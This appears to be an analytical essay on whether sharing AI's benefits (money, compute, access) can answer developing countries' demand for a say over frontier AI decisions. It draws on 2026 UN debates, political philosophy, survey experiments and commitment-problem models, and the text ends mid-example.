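# Sharing the benefits of AI and sharing decisions about AI

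## What can be shared: money, access and decisions

A small number of companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems, known as frontier AI. These systems affect people everywhere, but most countries have no part in deciding what gets built or when it is released. Diplomats and researchers have proposed two kinds of remedy. Benefit sharing would give other countries access to the gains from AI through money, computing power or use of the systems. Decision rights would give those countries recognised powers over what the companies build, release or have to stop. People disagree about whether sharing benefits would address the complaint about decisions or only compensate people for it.

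Both demands came up in New York in September 2026, as the UN General Assembly opened its 81st session. At a Security Council ministerial briefing on the risks of frontier AI on 23 September, Therese Kayikwamba Wagner, foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, said that developing countries "cannot be reduced to the role of mere users of technologies designed elsewhere", as The Straits Times reported in *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). She added that they should not merely receive standards that they had no adequate part in shaping. Five days later, Khalilur Rahman, the Bangladeshi foreign minister and President of the Assembly, closed the annual General Debate by noting that 128 delegations had raised AI in their speeches, up from five four years earlier.

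The number is roughly right. The Center on International Cooperation puts it at 128 of 194 statements in *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), while A News cites a separate tally of 122 countries in *60% of leaders mention AI at UN General Assembly speech* (2026). Rahman's other claim, that more delegations discussed AI than climate change, is less well supported. Global Issues' *The Takeaway Day 6* (2026) reports the claim, but his own spokesperson said that nearly three-quarters of speakers raised climate and a little over 60 per cent raised AI. Leaders who mentioned AI were also not necessarily asking for a vote on it.

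Wagner's remark contains two complaints that call for different answers. A country with its own chips, data and engineers is no longer just a user, but having them doesn't give it a part in writing the standards. Adan, Trager and colleagues (2024) make the same distinction in *Voice and Access in AI*. They ask how the countries of Africa, Latin America, much of Asia and parts of Eastern Europe could gain both a voice in governing AI and access to its capabilities.

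### Who decides now

Decisions about AI are mostly made by the companies that develop it. Each company chooses what to train, which tests to run before release, who may use the result and at what price. For example, according to *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025), in January 2025 OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT in seven UN member states, including China, Russia and Iran. Anthropic did not offer Claude in the same seven countries, or in Libya and Myanmar. People in Libya could therefore use ChatGPT but not Claude, because two companies in San Francisco had made different choices.

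Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, told the Security Council that "the most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone", according to Hürriyet Daily News in *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). He argued that governments accountable to the public should help shape those decisions, but his argument doesn't specify which governments. Involving only the American government would meet his condition without resolving Wagner's complaint.

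The American government's most recent arrangement leaves most decisions with the firms. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies agree to monitor their models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee all of this. According to *US AI accord* (Business Standard), the government does not appoint a common auditor or set a single testing method, and the companies will meet among themselves to set standards. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (The Western Journal, 2026) quotes the underlying principle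 that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely".

The US government has also resisted giving powers over AI to international bodies. In June Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the White House "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance" (Nextgov, *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’*, 2026). In the Security Council Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, asked for stronger regulatory frameworks and cross-border cooperation, and China is promoting its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization.

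The United States and China do talk to each other about AI. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington on 24 September, the US treasury secretary said that his government had proposed a bilateral mechanism for reporting AI incidents with national security implications. Slodkowski (2026) reports in *UN chief urges AI curbs in farewell assembly speech* that the idea grew out of talks on setting up a US–China AI dialogue. The Center on International Cooperation describes the outcome as a narrow deal on AI incidents.

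Everyone else finds out later or by accident. On the day of the Security Council briefing, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent, a system that acts on its own over many steps, had accessed a government health statistics database. Australia is rich and a close American ally, yet it had no recognised right to a say in how OpenAI trained or tested that agent. The legitimacy complaint is that a few states and companies have no right to settle alone a matter that affects everyone. Rich countries can therefore make this complaint too, although poor countries have the fewest other ways to press it.

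### Three routes for sharing benefits

Dennis and colleagues, half of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI, use "benefit sharing" to mean efforts that help other countries get the economic and wider social gains from AI, or get them sooner. They sort proposals by the stage of production at which the sharing happens.

The earliest stage is development resources: data, skilled people, knowledge of training methods and, above all, compute (the chips and data centres that AI needs). Training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, cost an estimated $78 million, and training Google's Gemini Ultra cost an estimated $191 million. Few governments could pay that much for a single model that may be out of date in a year. One proposal is a shared pool modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, where many states pay for machines that none would build alone.

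A company or a state can also share finished AI systems. It can widen access to a model through an application, through a programming interface that lets other software use it over the internet, or by publishing the model for anyone to download. Clare, Manning and Dennis, in a summary of the same title, give the example of regional pricing, where a company charges less in poorer countries. Lower prices don't help people who are offline, and only 37 per cent of people in sub-Saharan Africa were online in 2023.

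Finally, the financial proceeds of AI can be shared. A company might commit to giving away profits above some threshold, or a global fund might buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

The routes affect a recipient's independence differently. According to Clare and colleagues, development resources do the most to help a country build its own AI, but they also alarm the giver most, because the same chips and methods can be used for dangerous purposes. Access to finished systems is relatively easy to arrange, given safeguards against misuse. Money leaves the recipient freest to decide how to use it, but sharing it is hard to organise and may do nothing to help the recipient take part in developing AI. A government that only wants better clinics and schools could reasonably prefer money, but money would not satisfy one that objects to being a mere user of AI.

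Dennis and colleagues name three motives for sharing the benefits of AI. The first is inclusive growth, meaning faster development in low- and middle-income countries and some protection for workers whose jobs AI takes over. The second is technological self-determination, which they describe as a nation's capacity to develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own values and needs, without undue outside control. The third is geopolitical. A leading state may share benefits to win allies and markets, to draw other countries into common safety standards, or to make losing the race for AI seem less bad, so that countries have less reason to take risks to avoid losing.

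These motives can conflict within a single programme. As the paper points out, a country's dependence on American models is a failure if the aim is self-determination, but may be a success if the aim is to advance American foreign policy.

Self-determination comes closest to addressing the complaint about decisions, but only partly addresses it. A country with its own AI industry governs that industry. It may in time gain influence abroad, because a country with engineers and companies is harder to ignore, and Dennis and colleagues expect greater participation to bring greater influence. But this process is slow and indirect, and it gives nobody a right to be heard. In their recommendations, Dennis and colleagues therefore treat the representation of low- and middle-income countries in AI governance as a separate task from sharing benefits.

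### A scale of decision rights

Decision rights vary in strength. The weakest is a right to information, which requires a developer or its government to tell others what it plans or what has gone wrong. A right to consultation also requires the developer or government to hear the others' views before deciding, but not to follow them.

A vote counts towards the result, but the same share of the votes can give a member very different amounts of power, depending on the majority required. If one member holds 51 per cent of the votes and decisions need a simple majority, that member decides the result even when all the others vote against it. If decisions need a two-thirds majority, the same member needs support from some of the others.

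The holder of a veto can block a decision alone but cannot make anything happen. Two further powers are to inspect the chips, records and models first-hand and to halt work already under way.

The order is only rough. A state with inspectors in the data centre but no vote may well have more influence than a state that votes based on a summary from the developer. A power to halt is also of little use to someone who can't tell when to use it.

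On this scale, the arrangements of September 2026 offer outsiders very little. Under the proposed US–China mechanism, the two governments would share information about incidents that had already happened. The auditors under the White House accord do inspect, but their reports go to a committee of the company's own board. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, asked for more in his last address to the Assembly. He wanted the leading countries to share information on emerging risks, and he called for a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". That oversight would be close to the top of the scale if the overseers could enter laboratories.

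It also matters what the right is about. Four kinds of decision come up most often:

- **Training:** whether a company may start building a more capable system, with how much compute, and under what precautions.
- **Release:** who gets the system, in which countries, and whether as a paid service or as an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run.
- **Safety rules:** which tests a system must pass, who runs them, and what follows if it fails.
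- **Use of proceeds:** how much money goes abroad, to whom and for what.

Countries can have a strong right over money, access or decisions and no right over the other two. If the countries receiving money from an AI profits fund could veto its spending, they would control the money completely but have no influence on whether a company trains its next model. A developer that wanted to look generous while giving up little would offer this arrangement, because it would lose only control of money it had already agreed to give away.

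### Where benefits shade into power

In 2024 Michel Justen distinguished two kinds of offer the United States might make to other governments in return for agreements on AI. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and recipient largely unchanged, while power-sharing strengthens the recipient enough to shift it. His examples of power-sharing include handing over the trained parameters of a frontier model, supplying offensive military technology, and granting a veto over key decisions to develop or deploy AI. He thought that ordinary benefits might not be enough to secure a major concession, such as a rival giving up its own advanced AI programme.

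Justen called the line between benefits and power fuzzy, and it is, because the same kind of benefit can fall on either side depending on how much is given and on what terms. Money is normally a benefit, but a very large payment that the giver can never take back begins to look like power, since the recipient can spend it on building a rival. If a provider monitors compute and allows it only for running existing models, the recipient gains a service. With unrestricted compute, the recipient can train its own models and becomes one more party that decides what frontier AI will be.

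A place on a committee or working group can also be either a benefit or a share of power. Justen counted invitations to conferences, regular briefings and places on ethics working groups among the benefits a leading state could offer, but classed a seat with significant decision-making power as power-sharing. A place on a committee may therefore give its holder less power than a warehouse of chips would, depending on whether the committee decides anything and whether the member can vote.

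His test doesn't fully address the legitimacy complaint, because it measures relative power, and a country can gain much relative power without gaining any say in what others do. A state with enough chips can make decisions about its own models. When OpenAI decides about its next model, it may give that state the attention any competitor gets, but the state still has no right to be heard. Wagner's objection to receiving other people's standards would therefore still apply even if a country were given a lot of hardware.

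For any particular offer, two questions help to show what it amounts to: who can withdraw the benefit, and who sets its terms?

Compute is the clearest example of a benefit that can be withdrawn. Customers rent cloud computing over the internet, and Dennis and colleagues count it as an advantage that the provider can grant, adjust or withdraw access as needed. That gives the provider flexibility, but it also gives a health ministry that has built its records system on the service a reason to stay on good terms with the provider. Dennis and colleagues also warn that a state which plans around promised benefits and then loses them may end up more vulnerable than it was before the offer. This is one reason a promise without a share of control may not be believed.

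Even while a benefit continues, its terms can restrict the recipient just as much. A provider might forbid the recipient to develop competing models, or require it to buy cloud services only from the provider. The Clean Development Mechanism, a scheme under the Kyoto climate protocol, is a precedent. Many of its technology transfers came with restrictive intellectual property clauses, which made it hard for recipient countries to adapt green technology to local conditions.

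The answers to the two questions can differ. The developer of an open-weight model cannot take back the copies people have downloaded, but it alone chose what the model was trained to do and will choose whether the next model is open too. If a fund depends on yearly donations, its recipients may hold every vote on how to spend the money, but the donors can end the arrangement by not paying next year.

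## Can compensation answer a complaint about having no say?

Suppose a foreign AI company pays a small country the equivalent of a tenth of its national income every year, which the government may spend as it likes. The company is about to release a system that some of its own testers consider dangerous, and the government has no say in the release.

The country might have three different complaints. It might complain about unfair shares, on the grounds that a tenth is too little given what the company earns and what the country's workers and mines contributed. It might complain about imposed risk, on the grounds that the company is putting the country's people in danger without their agreement. Or it might complain about subordination, objecting to the relationship itself, in which the company decides and the country lives with the result, however well the company behaves. This last complaint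 comes closest to what Wagner told the Security Council.

A bigger payment helps with unfair shares. Philosophers disagree about what having a say is for, and so about whether a bigger payment can also do anything about risk or subordination.

### A say for everyone affected

The widest claim to a say rests on the all-affected principle. The political scientist Robert Dahl put it as a right of everyone affected by a government's decisions to participate in that government. The philosopher Robert Goodin gave the principle its most expansive form in *Enfranchising all affected interests, and its alternatives* (2007). His argument runs roughly like this:

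1. A democracy cannot choose its first electorate by a vote, because it would need an electorate to hold the vote. Some principle has to settle who belongs.
2. Shared territory and history matter only because people who live together usually affect one another's interests. The interests are therefore what should count.
3. Whom a decision actually affects depends on what the voters decide, which depends on who votes. To escape the circle, the electorate has to include everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect.
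4. Almost everyone in the world meets that condition for almost every decision.
5. Ideally, then, everyone should have a vote on everything, worldwide.

A reader's notes on the article (2021) include Goodin's example of a national fishing quota, which binds only domestic crews but also affects foreign ones. The example shows why he prefers his principle to the more familiar idea that only those who must obey a law should help make it. Similarly, nobody in the small country has to obey the AI company, but the release could affect everyone there.

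A worldwide electorate would include many people with no stake in a given question. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) argues that this does no harm, because people with nothing at stake will vote at random and so make no difference to the result. That seems optimistic, since a government with no stake in a decision might trade its vote for something it does care about. Goodin concedes that such votes would be a concern if they were not random.

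In the later *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he makes a more modest proposal for a new tier of government with limited powers, in which people would vote only on matters that cross borders. States could then no longer do things that affect people abroad "without giving those outsiders a proper say".

On Goodin's principle, the country keeps its claim to a say after it is paid, and the payment, if anything, strengthens that claim. A country that draws a tenth of its income from one company now has a stake in that company's prices, lawsuits and solvency, as well as in the safety of its products.

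Goodin applies the principle to governments, but the decision in the example belongs to a company. Fung and Gray, in *The All-Affected Principle*, note that most of the other contributors to their collection extend it to companies, charities and even individuals. Fung and Gray begin with a novel in which a billionaire in Texas fires sulphur into the atmosphere to cool the planet. The climate improves in some countries and gets worse in others, and those made worse off have no democratic way to object. An AI release is similar because one private decision distributes gains and dangers across the world. Fung and Gray also describe forms of influence weaker than a vote, such as a right to speak before a council or a rule that makes the decision-maker review the effects on outsiders. The principle therefore doesn't require a worldwide vote before each new model is released.

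*Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* accepts that Goodin's expansive reading of the principle is the only coherent one, but argues that this reading leaves the principle unable to draw boundaries between electorates, which was its original purpose. It also points out that if rights to participate come from interests, it is far from obvious that those rights should be equal. Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower version that includes only people affected by the foreseeable consequences of decisions a state has the legal authority and capacity to take. The small country would probably still qualify, because the company's home government could pass a law on releases and the company's own testers have foreseen the danger.

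*Defining the demos* would protect outsiders differently, by banning harm to them rather than giving them a vote. It argues that a self-governing group should face the same limit as individuals, who may run their own lives provided they do not injure others. This is attractive when everyone can recognise the injury, as when a factory poisons a river. But when experts dispute how dangerous an AI system is, someone has to decide how much risk counts as an injury, and the small country will want to know who decides.

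According to the notes on his 2007 article, Goodin accepts that a worldwide vote on everything is impossible, and suggests as the next best thing that international law could compensate people whose interests suffer. The whole world would still agree on the body of law that sets the compensation, whereas the company in the example chose its own figure.

### The kind master

Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition that goes back to ancient Rome, starts from freedom instead of interests. In an interview with Persuasion, he used the Roman image of a slave with a kind and gentle master. The master may never hit the slave or give him a harsh order, but he is still a slave. Pettit told Prospect, in *Just freedom*, that you cannot be free if you live under another person's will, even if that person is really nice to you.

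He argues that a person is free only if no one has unchecked power to interfere with their choices. A master who declines to use such a power still has it, so neither kindness nor generosity can make the slave free.

In *The globalized republican ideal*, Pettit (2016) extends this to whole peoples, arguing for a world in which no people is dominated by another state, an international agency or a multinational corporation. This extension relies on the claim, which *The Domination of States* (2016) attributes to him, that whoever dominates a state also dominates its individual citizens.

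For Pettit, the payment in the example is like the kindness of the master. It may well make the country's position worse, because the company could threaten to stop it. Where taxes raise a fifth of national income, a payment on this scale would equal half of all tax revenue, and few finance ministers would oppose a company that supplied so much. Pettit recognises this kind of pressure, and E-International Relations quotes him on the control that states exercise over others "on the basis of greater economic power".

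Pettit's argument doesn't by itself support giving each country a vote, however. Goodin would count one vote among 190 as a success, but it would leave a small country about as exposed as before, because the other members could outvote it every time. Domination ends when the weaker party has a check it can actually use, such as a court that can stop a release or a right to contest the release before an independent body.

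Pettit's view faces a difficulty because almost every country could be harmed by another country's laboratories, dams or reactors. If the mere capacity to do harm is domination, then everyone is dominated, and calling something domination is no longer much of a complaint. His best answer is that domination requires unchecked power, and that a neighbour's reactor is normally subject to inspectors, courts and treaties. The AI company in the example is not subject to any of these abroad.

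### When only results count

Richard Arneson, in *Democracy Is Not Intrinsically Just* (2004), rejects the assumption that people have a right to a say at all. His argument can be put in four steps:

1. To have a vote is to have some power over other people's lives.
2. Nobody has a right to power over others unless giving them that power leads to the best results, above all in protecting everyone's basic rights.
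3. A fair procedure therefore has no value apart from what it brings about.
4. If people would do better without a say than with one, nobody wrongs them by withholding it.

On this view, enough benefit could settle the complaint. Suppose, for illustration, that the country's yearly income is 100, so the payment is 10, and that the release brings a 1 per cent chance of a disaster that would cost the country five years' income, or 500. The expected loss is 5, so the payment leaves the country 5 ahead. At a 2 per cent chance the country breaks even, and above that it loses.

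An instrumentalist might still want the country to have some say, because so much depends on whether the chance is 1 per cent or 4 per cent. The company has the best information about this, but also the strongest reason to settle on a low number. A right to see the test results, or to send an independent inspector, would be worth having because it would correct the number. If the country's officials couldn't understand the tests, their say would be worth little on Arneson's terms.

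Many democrats think having a say matters partly because it recognises people as equals. In *Inequality as a Challenge to Democracy*, the International Panel on Social Progress describes democracy as a public recognition of citizens' equal status, which lets everyone see that they are being treated as equals even while they disagree. A payment can't easily give that recognition, and a large payment from a rich company may suggest that the recipients are not its equals. An instrumentalist would answer that people show respect by looking after each other's interests, so a vote that leads to disaster doesn't show respect for anyone.

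### Mixed standards for global institutions

In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane tried to avoid choosing between procedure and results. They thought that neither of the usual tests of legitimacy worked for bodies such as the World Trade Organization. The consent of states is too weak a test, since many governments do not represent their people and weak governments may have no real choice. Requiring full global democracy is too demanding, since nothing like it exists.

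They therefore combine several standards. An institution should have the continuing consent of democratic states. It should not persistently violate the least controversial human rights. It should produce benefits that feasible alternatives would not, follow its own rules, and pursue its declared goals. It should also be open enough for outsiders to get reliable information about it and to challenge how it works and what it is for. An institution that meets these standards can be legitimate without giving each affected person a vote.

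Buchanan and Keohane's standards are a reasonable test for a company that decides by itself what risks other countries will run, because it is doing part of a regulator's work, even though it isn't a global institution and doesn't claim a right to rule. The payment would help the company meet only one of the standards, comparative benefit. It would not make the test results public or give the country anywhere to challenge the decision to release. The standards would require that the small country have information and a real opportunity to object, but not necessarily a vote or a veto.

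### What money can and cannot buy

The four positions agree more about unfair shares than they seem to. If the country's only complaint is that it gets too little, the company can answer it by paying more. The two may still disagree about how much is fair, and the company should not decide that alone, but a payment can settle the disagreement because it is about money.

Imposed risk is harder to compensate for. A payment can make up for some harms, such as a few months of disrupted hospital records, but nobody can compensate the dead, and a disaster large enough to ruin the country might also ruin the company, leaving no one to pay. Money received in advance can buy protection, such as backup systems and trained staff, but only against dangers that a country can guard against within its own borders.

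It also matters whether the country could have refused. If a developer demolishes someone's house and then sends a cheque, the owner has a complaint even if the cheque is generous, whereas an owner who agreed to sell at an acceptable price does not. The company's payment is like the cheque, because the release goes ahead whether or not the country takes the money. If the country could refuse both the payment and the risk, accepting them would be a form of consent, but the power to refuse the risk is a veto over the release.

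Subordination is the complaint that compensation does least to answer. Even a payment large enough to count as what Justen called power-sharing would leave the country without a say in the company's decision. Arneson wouldn't consider this a loss, provided the country did well enough, but Pettit would consider it the main wrong.

### Experiments on payment and voice

These arguments are about whether an arrangement is legitimate. Researchers have also studied whether people believe that arrangements are legitimate, a question Buchanan and Keohane treat separately. People can be content with an unjust arrangement or angry at a just one, so surveys can't refute Pettit or Arneson, but they can show whether offering benefits is likely to quiet a complaint.

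The best-known result comes from Switzerland, where the authorities were looking for somewhere to store nuclear waste. *The Cost of Price Incentives* (Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee, 1997) reports that 50.8 per cent of 305 residents interviewed in a possible host community said they would accept the site. The interviewers then repeated the question, adding that the Swiss parliament would pay every resident a yearly sum, which varied between respondents from about $2,175 to $6,525. Acceptance fell to 24.6 per cent. When the interviewers raised the offer for those who had refused, only one person changed their mind.

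Frey and Oberholzer-Gee argue that many residents had been willing to accept the site out of civic duty, and that the money displaced this motive. The survey can't show that people want a say rather than a payment, because the interviewers asked everyone for their agreement both times and changed only the money.

It's also doubtful how far the result applies to AI. The Swiss residents were deciding whether to accept a burden for their own country's sake. Hardly anyone feels a civic duty to help a foreign company release a product, so a payment would have less sense of duty to displace.

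In *Voice, Control, and Procedural Justice* (1990), Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley tested whether being able to give an opinion makes a procedure seem fairer. They gave 179 undergraduates a task with a performance target. Some students could give their opinion before the experimenter set the target, others only after it was final, and the rest not at all. Those who spoke beforehand rated the procedure fairest, followed by those who spoke afterwards and then those who never spoke.

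This result supports both sides. People seem to value a hearing partly because it might change the decision, which is why speaking beforehand scored higher. But they also value it when it can't change anything. Arneson's theory doesn't explain this, and a cynical developer could exploit it. A company that held a consultation after settling its release date might get some credit for fairness without giving up any control over the date.

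Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg report a survey experiment on international organisations dealing with economics, security and climate in *Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations* (2019). In four countries in different parts of the world, they varied what respondents learned about how an organisation makes decisions and how well it performs, and looked at how this changed people's views of its legitimacy. Both procedure and performance mattered, so good results help an organisation's standing, but people still care how it decides.

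None of the three experiments compared people offered money with people offered a say. They also studied individuals, and states differ from individuals in relevant ways. A student in a laboratory can't easily tell whether speaking made a difference, but a foreign ministry can compare its written submission with the final text. Ministries also deal with the same counterparts for years, so they will probably stop being impressed by hearings that never change anything. Money, though, may work better on states than on villagers, because the officials who accept it are often not the people who will bear the risk.

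The findings apply best to governments that depend on public opinion. If voters regard a payment as a bribe, or resent a foreign company deciding for them, their leaders have reason to take up the complaint. Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg's results are the most directly relevant here, though they asked about public organisations, not private companies.

### Objections from the Global South, and a reply

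Some critics object to the idea of "sharing" altogether. In *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing*, Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) argue that it may mirror dependency, and that calling the profits "benefits" appears to deny that they come from extraction. They add that earlier schemes rarely reduced imbalances of power. For instance, countries that supplied genetic samples for research usually didn't get the resulting benefits, such as pandemic-related products. They also say that developing countries remain behind in space despite the United Nations' call for exploration to benefit all humankind.

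Two brief examples can't establish the general record, and Wiaterek and Snoeij don't conclude that benefit sharing is useless. They want countries with market power to bargain for better terms, and suggest India, which they describe as OpenAI's second-largest market. India might ask for access to frontier systems and the means to develop its own. This influence would come from trade, so it would do little for a country whose market is too small to matter to any company.

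In July 2026, two civil society groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, made a harsher criticism. Their *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026) says that "the emerging AI order lacks legitimacy" and argues that communities in the Global South supply labour, minerals, land, energy and water for AI "without the voice and power to shape and benefit" from it.

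This changes the complaint about unfair shares. If the small country's mines and workers helped to build the system, the yearly payment is at least partly a debt, so the company can't present it as generosity or expect silence about the release in return.

The groups' demands are less about voting than their language suggests. They want an end to what they call AI extractivism, action on corporate impunity, fairer rules on data, and investment in public compute. They also want AI cooperation to follow "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental law under which all states share a duty but richer ones carry more of it. None of the five headings mentions a vote or a veto. Several of the demands would still limit what companies may do, and public compute would give countries computing power they could use without a company's permission.

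An obvious reply to both sets of critics is that people in poverty may reasonably put material gains first. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, cite estimates that 70 per cent of children in low- and middle-income countries cannot read a simple text by the age of ten, and that only 27 per cent of people in low-income countries are online. A government facing those figures might well prefer teachers and internet cables to a seat on a committee about frontier models. Wiaterek, in *New Global Governance Window*, also warns that it would be unjust to hold back AI tools that could help to distribute vaccines or raise crop yields.

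In the same essay, though, she draws on the economist Amartya Sen, who counted both poverty and tyranny as kinds of "unfreedom", and she adds exclusion from making the rules for AI to the list. Sen's approach does not rank these unfreedoms in a fixed order. Okolo and Raji likewise ask for both redistribution and meaningful participation.

The reply is convincing about schools and clinics. It is weaker about the dangerous release, because poor countries have the least to fall back on if something goes wrong. It also relies on those countries having been asked what they prefer. If the company had offered the small country either the payment or a right to block the release, and the government had chosen the payment, that would be good evidence of the government's priorities. But the company offered only the payment, which almost any poor country would accept, whatever it thought of the company's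 right to decide.

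## Why a promise of benefits may not be believed without a share of control

The small country's finance minister has a more practical worry, that the company's yearly payment will stop. The company pays because it wants something, perhaps customers, sites for data centres or a quiet reception for its next release. Once it no longer needs those things, it will be better off keeping the money, and the minister knows this. Economists call this a commitment problem, in which people don't believe a promise because whoever made it will later gain by breaking it and nobody can enforce it. A share of control might help, because a country with power over the payment depends less on the company's good will.

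### The vote as a way of making a promise last

In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) ask why rich elites in nineteenth-century Europe gave the vote to people who would use it to tax them. The elites could have kept power and paid the poor more. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that the poor would not have believed the payments would continue once the danger of revolt had passed.

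Their model has a rich elite, which starts with all the political power, and a poor majority. Each period runs as follows:

1. Everyone learns whether the poor are in a position to revolt. This happens with probability q. In other periods a revolt would gain them nothing.
2. The elite either extends the vote for good or keeps power and sets the tax rate itself.
3. The poor decide whether to revolt. A revolt always succeeds, but it destroys part of the country's wealth and leaves the elite with nothing.
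4. If there is no revolt and the poor have the vote, they choose the highest tax that won't drive production into the untaxed economy.

An elite that has kept power pays the poor nothing in quiet periods, so what the poor can expect without the vote depends on how often they can threaten a revolt. Suppose, for illustration, that the highest tax brings the poor 10 a year, that they value each year's income at nine-tenths of the previous year's, and that a revolt is worth 50 to them. With the vote they receive 10 every year, worth 100 in total. Without it they receive 10 now and 10 in each later year when they can threaten a revolt, worth 10 + 90q, where q is the chance that they can do so in any given year. If that chance is one in ten, the total is only 19, and they will revolt unless they get the vote. If it is eight in ten, the total is 82, and they will accept the money.

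So a group that is often dangerous is less likely to get the vote, because it can believe a promise of money. Acemoglu and Robinson think this may explain why Germany, which had the largest left-wing party in Europe, built a welfare state while an elite kept control of the government. They issued a correction in 2018, which according to *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) concerned the proposition containing this result. The exact point at which an elite would give votes rather than money is therefore less certain than the reasoning behind it.

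### How well the history fits

Acemoglu and Robinson draw their evidence from Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. In Britain, a recession and the Hyde Park riots came shortly before the Reform Act of 1867, which made working-class voters the majority in every urban constituency. Taxes then rose from about 8 per cent of national product in 1867 to nearly 19 per cent in 1927, and the proportion of ten-year-olds in school rose from 40 per cent in 1870 to 100 per cent in 1900. In Sweden, Conservatives defeated a proposal for full male suffrage in 1917 but accepted it the next year, when they thought workers' protests looked like the start of a revolution.

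The evidence in *Why did the West extend the franchise?* on the earlier British act of 1832 is weaker. The paper quotes the prime minister, Earl Grey, as saying that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". Osborne (2017), in *Comment on a passage in "Why did the West extend the franchise?"*, found that the quotation joins remarks from different occasions. He also argues that by "revolution" Grey meant sweeping changes to the electoral system, such as universal suffrage, not an uprising.

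*Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution* (Aidt and Franck, 2015) gives better evidence that fear of revolution mattered to the reform of 1832. Farm labourers rioted across the English countryside between the elections of 1830 and 1831, and the second election was in effect a referendum on reform. Aidt and Franck counted the riots within 10 kilometres of each of the 244 English constituencies. Constituencies with more riots nearby swung further towards pro-reform candidates. On the most cautious estimate, this effect explains about half of those candidates' gains. The riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which was held before most of them took place. This suggests that the riots weren't simply more common in places that already favoured reform.

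But the rioting labourers did not get the vote. The act enlarged the electorate from 2–3 per cent of the English population to 4–6 per cent. In Acemoglu and Robinson's own model, a reform that leaves the poor in the minority has no value as a commitment. Fear of the labourers may have helped to pass the act, but the act gave them no such commitment. *The Political Economy of Suffrage Reform* argues that the act's sponsors mainly wanted to restrain the executive, and notes that redistribution began only decades later. The reforms of 1867 and 1884 fit the theory better.

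Threats don't always produce concessions, either. *Channeling the "Restless Spirit of Innovation"* (2011) points out that earlier British revolts had united the elite against reform. *Collective Action and Representation in Autocracies* found that peasants in imperial Russia received less representation in districts where they had rebelled more often, as the model predicts, but redistribution in later years did not follow the pattern the commitment theory requires. *Democracy by Mistake* examines all democratisations since 1800 and concludes that theories in which rulers deliberately share power may help explain up to a third of them.

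The theory is therefore a poor general explanation of the history of democracy. Its point about promises can still hold, because it requires only that the promiser's reasons to keep the promise will weaken and that the recipient can foresee this.

### A payment that lasts while the recipients are needed

The small country can't overthrow a foreign AI company, but it can stop cooperating. It might close its market, withhold minerals or refuse to follow the company's preferred standards. A simple repeated game can illustrate, though not estimate, how much such a threat can secure.

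Each year the recipients provide cooperation worth c to the holder of the AI, and the holder then decides whether to pay them T. If the holder ever fails to pay, the recipients permanently stop cooperating. The discount factor d measures how much the holder values a gain next year compared with the same gain now.

- If the holder always pays, it gains c − T every year, which is worth (c − T)/(1 − d) in total.
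- If it stops, it gains c this year, since the recipients have already cooperated, and nothing afterwards.
- It therefore keeps paying only if (c − T)/(1 − d) is at least c, which simplifies to T ≤ d × c.

With d = 0.9 and c = 100, the holder can credibly promise up to 90 a year. Suppose AI then does more of the work that the recipients used to do, or finds substitutes for what they supply, so that c falls to 20. The holder will now pay at most 18, and a promise of 50 a year is no longer credible. More patience would raise this limit only to 20, because even a holder that cared about the future as much as the present would not pay more for the recipients' cooperation than it is worth.

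If everyone can see the fall coming, payments may drop a year early, because the holder pays after the recipients have provided this year's cooperation and so pays only to secure next year's.

The game probably overstates the recipients' power, because it assumes that they act together and never give in. In practice, a holder that stopped paying forty countries could offer two or three of them a private deal, and each would be tempted to take it. But a company that breaks its word to one group may lose the trust of others, and c should also include the value of that trust.

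Countries whose cooperation will stay valuable can therefore safely accept benefits without a vote, as German workers did. A country whose bargaining power is about to shrink has more reason to ask for something that will last, and has to ask while whoever controls the AI still needs its cooperation. Many developing countries may be closer to this second case, if they mainly offer labour that AI could replace.

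### What the contract leaves out

A written contract would let a court make the company pay, but no contract can cover every situation, especially in a field where the product changes every few months. In *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, Grossman and Hart (1986) distinguish specific rights, which the contract lists, from residual rights, which cover everything the contract does not mention. They define owning something as holding the residual rights over it.

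In their example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies. The book sells well and the publisher wants more, but the contract doesn't cover a second printing, so the printer, which owns the press, decides whether to do one. The two will probably still reach a deal, since both can gain from it, but the printer can ask for more of the profit because it can refuse.

The same could happen to a health ministry with a ten-year contract for a diagnostic AI model. In the fourth year, the developer builds a much better system, which the contract doesn't cover. Say the new system is worth 60 to the ministry and costs the developer 20 to provide, so a deal creates a gain of 40. If the developer can refuse and the two sides split the gain equally, the ministry pays 40 and gains 20. If the ministry had the right to decide whatever the contract doesn't cover, it could insist on paying only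 the cost of 20 and would gain 40.

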